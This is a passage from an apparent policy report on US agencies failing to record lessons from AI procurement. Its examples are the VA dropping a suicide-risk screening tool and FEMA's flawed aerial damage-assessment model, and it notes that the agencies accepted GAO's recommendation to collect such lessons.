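Agencies could produce some of the missing evidence themselves. For example, an office could introduce override logs in half of its teams first and see whether those teams' decisions improved. But agencies often fail to record even what they have already learned. GAO studied AI purchases at four agencies and found that none required staff to write down lessons from them.

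Veterans Affairs tried a tool that looked for signs of suicidal thinking in veterans' survey answers. It dropped the tool in January 2023 because it improved too little on existing methods to justify the extra cost. Officials based this decision on an assessment, but they did not document it for colleagues who were buying other suicide prevention tools.

FEMA officials similarly noticed that a model for assessing disaster damage from aerial images did not reliably distinguish between types of dwelling. They also expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the supplier but kept no record of what they had said, and FEMA extended its use of the supplier by 12 months. FEMA staff using the same contract elsewhere in the country might have had to discover the same faults themselves. By February 2026 FEMA had retired that tool too. All four agencies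 accepted GAO's recommendation to start collecting such lessons, and Homeland Security, FEMA's parent department, planned to change its guidance by July 2026.
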